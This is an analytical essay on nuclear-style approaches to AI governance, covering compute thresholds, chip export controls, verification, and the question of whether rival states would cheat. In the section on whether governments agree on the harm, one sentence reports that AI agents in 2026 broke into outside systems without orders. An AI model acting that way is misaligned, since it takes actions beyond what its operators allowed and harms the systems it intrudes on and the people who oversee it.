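*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a successor to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and cloud computing from states that refused to do the same. The benefits would compensate members for regulating. Cutting off outsiders would stop them from using laxer rules to undercut members.

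The plan relies on the chip industry being very concentrated. O'Keefe wrote that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The allies therefore had something they could offer to some countries and withhold from others, as the suppliers of reactor fuel did.

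O'Keefe did not expect states to let a world regulator run their AI industries. Under O'Keefe's scheme, each state would write common standards into its own laws, and experts from a central body would inspect how well it followed them. Members could expel a state that broke the rules, and that state would then lose access to chips and models. The scheme would not cover models without dangerous abilities.

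He also wanted poorer countries to help decide what they received, since many think the IAEA's assistance has fallen short. But a member might collect chips and model weights, then leave and keep both. Providing access to a model on another country's servers would be safer because the provider can end it. That would also make the access less valuable to the recipient, as Anthropic's foreign customers found out in June 2026.

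*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes "NPT+", a proposal by Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept norms on its use and share the benefits. This might need less intrusive monitoring than a ban, but it would also reproduce the treaty's division between states that have the technology and states that don't.

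Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both technology executives, start from deterrence. They argue that each great power could sabotage the other's data centres, so neither could safely try to dominate through AI. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They would also keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states by controlling chips and protecting model weights, while the United States strengthened its own AI industry.

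### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

The most demanding proposal would bind the leading powers too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry.

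The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially control its executive council. It would mainly limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train another one on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored building. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations and about two years to reach the upper one of 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be too slow to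 matter much.

That holds only while training methods stay the same. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, well below the banned level. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts lower the threshold as models reach the same performance with less computing. Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that advances towards superintelligence. This goes much further than guarding uranium, because it restricts ideas. In the United States, it would revive the free-speech objections that programmers raised against the encryption rules.

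Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead, exposing secrets to inspectors, hurting industry and creating some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They think the danger of continuing is greater. They also hope that people who fear mass unemployment or misuse will support a halt even if they don't fear extinction, which would make it an incompletely theorized agreement.

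The draft is closer to the 1946 plan than to the NPT in that it asks the strongest parties to stop. It may be easier to start than the 1946 plan, since China already has advanced AI, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb. But the United States and China would still have to decide who shows what first. Scher and colleagues propose introducing the treaty in stages, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

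### The case against a nuclear framework

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn set out three objections in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which provides less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters to rival states mainly because of the bomb. Most uses of AI will be commercial, and even armies will often use it for tasks such as planning repairs. A rule strict enough to stop every dangerous use would therefore interfere with a large part of the economy.

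They also argue that AI has no input that can be withheld from others the way enriched uranium can. Smugglers already move advanced chips, China has strong reasons to learn to make them, and better algorithms can partly replace them. The nuclear system is, in their words, "essentially an export cartel", and a cartel works only while outsiders cannot get the product elsewhere. Export controls can gain time, but governments then have to decide how to use it.

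Finally, AI's strategic value increases gradually as models improve, whereas even an old, crude atomic bomb changes how other states treat its owner. This makes it hard to say which model should count as the equivalent of a bomb. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage all at once, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. This is where they differ most from Scher and colleagues, whose whole treaty is about that possibility.

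Horowitz and Kahn would rather adapt existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. Such standards can help a hospital or an army decide whether to trust a system. They are less useful against someone who wants to do harm. A country can turn away an aircraft whose certificates don't meet the standard, but a criminal can run a downloaded model without passing any such check.

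The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that society should answer that problem with resilience, by strengthening its defences where attacks arrive instead of trying to keep AI from spreading. A request for a persuasive e-mail doesn't show a model whether the user is a salesman or a fraudster, but a spam filter can check where the message came from. They also feared that confining AI to a few companies would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed. Their case is stronger for fraud and software flaws than for epidemics, which take much longer to prepare for.

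### Why the answer may depend on what AI becomes

Vermeer thinks the choice of model should follow from characteristics that AI may or may not turn out to have.

| If AI turns out to be | The closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Seriously dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical things that governments can monitor | Nuclear technology |
| Very dangerous but easy to obtain | Genetic engineering |
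| Of little risk | The internet |

He uses encryption mainly to warn against rules that depend on controlling software or that put national security in conflict with economic strength. He also points out that AI is a group of technologies, so different kinds of AI may need different rules.

By late 2026 the most advanced models fitted first one of his descriptions and then another. Training the first model with a new ability takes enormous resources, which favours nuclear-style control. A few months later, an open-weight model that anyone can download may have much of the same ability. Controls on chips could delay the training of that first model, but they would do little about an open-weight model already in circulation.

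Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND argue from nuclear history that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and see a benefit in restraint. As Hatz summarises their argument, the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance. The NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

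O'Keefe's plan has trouble meeting this condition because it starts from the lead of the United States and its allies and leaves open whether China may join. He could answer that a plan can work without a rival's consent as long as the members can withhold chips, but the plan would then depend on the excludability that Horowitz and Kahn dispute. A rival may also think that accepting a share of the benefits means accepting second place permanently.

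### Borrowing from biosecurity

The biological model combines professional norms, customer screening and different levels of access. It appeals to people who think AI is dangerous but too widely available to be controlled like nuclear technology. According to Vermeer, private researchers in both AI and genetic engineering lead the work, often warn of the risks themselves, and look to national bodies for guidance.

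Parts of this approach already exist. Restricting a model capable of hacking to vetted users resembles the proposed tiers of access to data on pathogens. A cloud company that checks its customers is taking a precaution that DNA suppliers also take. But a DNA supplier can also check the sequence being ordered, whereas a cloud company may see only who is paying and how much computing they use. That may not be enough to tell whether a large training run will produce a medical model or a weapon.

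Norms among scientists may transfer less well to AI. Vermeer attributes the success of the pause before Asilomar to a small community, a narrow technical question and wide agreement that the risks were real. He doubts that a moratorium on AI research would succeed without such agreement. AI companies also have far more money at stake than the molecular biologists of 1975 had. The American government restricts dangerous biology mainly by refusing to fund it, which is little threat to companies that raise their own capital.

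The biological record is another reason for caution. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as not dual-use, but explains that he is describing policy at the time of Asilomar. The rules made there covered accidents, not weapons, so anyone applying the biological model to AI would still need another way to deal with a hostile state, which is the hardest part of the problem.

### What a comparison can do when it doesn't fit

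Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She accepted most of the objections to an "IAEA for AI": software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the field, AI changes faster than institutions do, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has united governments. But she found that much of the literature does not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology.

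The comparison supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help describe how AI differs. It can also help people avoid mistakes. Toby Ord, for instance, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a developer shouldn't count on secrecy to gain time for safety work at the end of a race. Finally, the comparison can make bold ideas respectable. If the American government once seriously proposed international ownership of uranium mines, an international body for AI chips is at least worth discussing.

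This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a list of differences settles the argument, but it is also an easy position to hold, because it counts the comparison as useful whether a nuclear rule transfers or fails. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case and recommend something for AI, so her review can show what people have learned from nuclear history, but not whether they would have learned more from aviation or finance. Horowitz and Kahn object to this neglect of alternatives, since time spent on an IAEA for AI could go to ordinary standards. A fair test would be whether a nuclear lesson changed a decision that other precedents would not have changed.

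### Can governments withhold chips?

American controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, is meant to end much of this. BIS (2026), the export office of the US Commerce Department, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid existing restrictions.

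Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres that share work count as one, and that those already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for American companies.

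The obligation continues after the sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later gives restricted customers more computing than the limit allows must get permission. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The United States has thus added a biosecurity-style check on customers to a nuclear-style control on an input.

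The limit is still loose by the draft treaty's standards. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. The rule could slow the largest Chinese projects, but it would not stop a training run of the size that Scher and colleagues want to prohibit.

The rule also differs from nuclear trade, in which a country could usually buy a reactor if it accepted safeguards. The new limit applies to Chinese companies because of where they are based, so they cannot lift it simply by admitting inspectors. As it stands, the rule is more like a Cold War trade embargo than the exchange in the NPT. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will judge licence applications case by case, so a bargain is still possible.

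Smuggling shows how hard chips are to track. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia since March 2023. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the American government confirmed in November that it was investigating the company over chip exports. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites an earlier allegation that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion of chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys the law and disputes the reports.

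At the price that Scher and colleagues give, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100s, although smugglers may have bought newer chips or whole servers. If the allegation is true, smuggling on that scale would be a serious failure to control chips, which are supposed to be as controllable for AI as uranium is for nuclear weapons. It would also suggest that Chinese buyers still found American chips hard to replace.

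Export controls may undermine themselves over time. The longer the United States withholds chips from China, the more China gains by making its own, and the less a later treaty could rely on withholding them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that too much control would cut American companies off from large markets and could endanger the country's lead in AI. It preferred to set different terms for different groups of countries and use chips as a bargaining tool.

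Supporters of chip controls should lose confidence if a Chinese company trains a model as good as the best American ones, either mainly on Chinese chips or with far less computing power. Critics should reconsider if Chinese developers fall steadily further behind under the new rule and a shortage of chips is clearly the reason. Published models would be a poor measure of how far behind they are, because Chinese companies have begun to hold back their strongest ones.

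### Can anyone verify limits on training and use?

A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so it leaves more physical evidence than a biological experiment. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, intelligence, power use, whistleblowers and inspections. Inspectors would then check whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one. At first, they would need continuous physical access, because secure devices that could report this from inside the chip are not ready.

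Al Ramiah and colleagues describe several such devices. A chip might stop after a set number of operations until it received a new licence, or work only with a fixed group of other chips so that its owner couldn't assemble a larger cluster. But a government that owns the building where a chip is kept can take the chip apart. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how well these devices would withstand a well-funded adversary, or whether monitoring would be affordable.

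Choussat and Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that governments don't need to wait to slow AI development. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside each other's leading AI companies, talk to employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of computing use. Companies already keep much of this information. With this access, inspectors could enforce more specific limits than a cap on computing operations, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research on their own.

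Choussat and Khoja's plan would probably catch more cheating than sensors on chips, but it would reveal far more secrets. They reply that rivals can already steal most of these through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. They compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's warheads, but those inspectors could count a warhead without learning how to build it. A foreign inspector who could read everything inside Anthropic or OpenAI might see unfixed software flaws that the company's models had found, and could pass them to his country's hackers.

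Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control applies to AI because inspections must find enough cheating without making the inspected country too vulnerable. Mauricio Baker, in a study of nuclear verification cited by Hatz, argues that this problem may be manageable for AI if governments focus on hardware and prepare verification methods early. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have hardly begun to prepare together. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to do so.

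An experiment could narrow this dispute. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a real data centre, another would inspect it, and a third would record which secrets the inspectors learned. If inspectors repeatedly found the run and learned little else, sceptics would have much less reason to call verification impossible. If they missed it, or found it only by reading everything, supporters of a treaty should accept that their method is not ready. Allies could run the first trials, although a hostile government would try harder to deceive inspectors.

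### Do governments agree on the harm?

In 2024 Vermeer found that descriptions of AI catastrophes were much less detailed than scenarios for nuclear war. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the nuclear system to a global consensus that formed after the bomb was used. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that surpasses humans at every task. The survey results show serious concern among researchers, but also wide disagreement.

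In 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without orders, and their developers had to explain why. Choussat and Khoja report that on 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. In September the United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents.

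These steps are evidence of agreement about accidents and loss of control in computer networks, but only weak evidence of agreement about extinction, since someone can want warnings about a runaway hacking program without believing that AI might kill everyone. Employees and companies also don't speak for governments. Trump still opposes international regulation, and neither country has accepted a limit on its most capable models.

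As in 1946, each side may fear the other's advantage more than the shared danger, so an AI disaster might lead to a race for protection as easily as to a treaty. If the American and Chinese governments published the same definition of a dangerous ability and used it to delay models of their own, that would be good reason to give up the view that the harm is too disputed for common rules. Another serious incident that made both governments speed up AI development would cast doubt on the view that a shock will produce agreement.

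### Can governments bind private companies?

Many critics of the nuclear comparison stress that companies build the leading AI models, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. Governments still have power over these companies. In June 2026, a single American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everybody. States can also make companies admit inspectors, as they do at chemical plants.

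Whether a government will bind its own companies is less certain. O'Keefe thought his plan would work best if private companies did most of the development and states regulated them in good faith. He warned that states might go easy on national champions, and that their own military projects would be even harder to regulate. For example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was sending Nvidia technology to China.

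The November rule extends American power to foreign data centres, since their owners need American chips. But it also formally abolishes a never-enforced export control on some model weights. Weights have no real counterpart in nuclear technology. A company that publishes them hands over the finished product, and whoever downloads it needs far fewer chips to run it than the company used to train it.

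The June order is better evidence that a government can stop a company suddenly than that it can enforce a shared rule for years. People who doubt that national regulators can carry out a treaty should change their minds if a government makes a leading domestic company give up a profitable model to keep an international promise, and outsiders can confirm it. The case for trusting those regulators will be much weaker if governments instead grant exemptions whenever a foreign rival catches up.

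### Would rivals cheat?

The Soviet Union built its largest biological weapons programme after promising not to have one. Choussat and Khoja think a secret AI project would be harder to hide, because so few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could compare the makers' sales with the chips that each country declares, then check satellite pictures and electricity use. A government that refused inspections would risk sabotage.

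Chips are separate objects, so counting them is easier than measuring plutonium dissolved in a pipe. But small gaps in the count could matter. Suppose a country has five million H100s and inspectors can account for 99% of them. At the speed assumed earlier, the missing 50,000 could carry out 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, in about 23 days. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a state that could break the rule so quickly would need very close inspection.

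The calculation doesn't show that cheating would be easy, because a secret project would also need skilled staff, months of experiments and a building with a large power supply, and any employee might report it. One forbidden model also might not give its owner a decisive advantage. If the value of AI rises gradually, as Horowitz and Kahn think, a small violation would bring only a small gain. The temptation to cheat would be much greater if superintelligence offered a lasting lead, so the people who most want a treaty also have the most reason to worry about violations.

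Threats of sabotage might deter some violations, but states need a clear point at which to carry them out. A state can see a nuclear test, while an improvement in an AI model may look like ordinary progress. Iran's case also suggests that attacks can make monitoring harder. After the bombing of its nuclear sites, inspectors lost track of its uranium. Governments that expected attacks on their data centres would have reason to scatter and hide their chips.

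A reliable count of the world's advanced chips would be the most useful evidence. If independent estimates based on factory, customs and electricity records agreed closely, fear of a large secret project would be harder to justify. If investigators found a large data centre that foreign intelligence had missed for years, as inspectors found Iraq's enrichment programme after the 1991 Gulf War, supporters of a treaty would have to seek much more intrusive inspections or accept a less ambitious limit.
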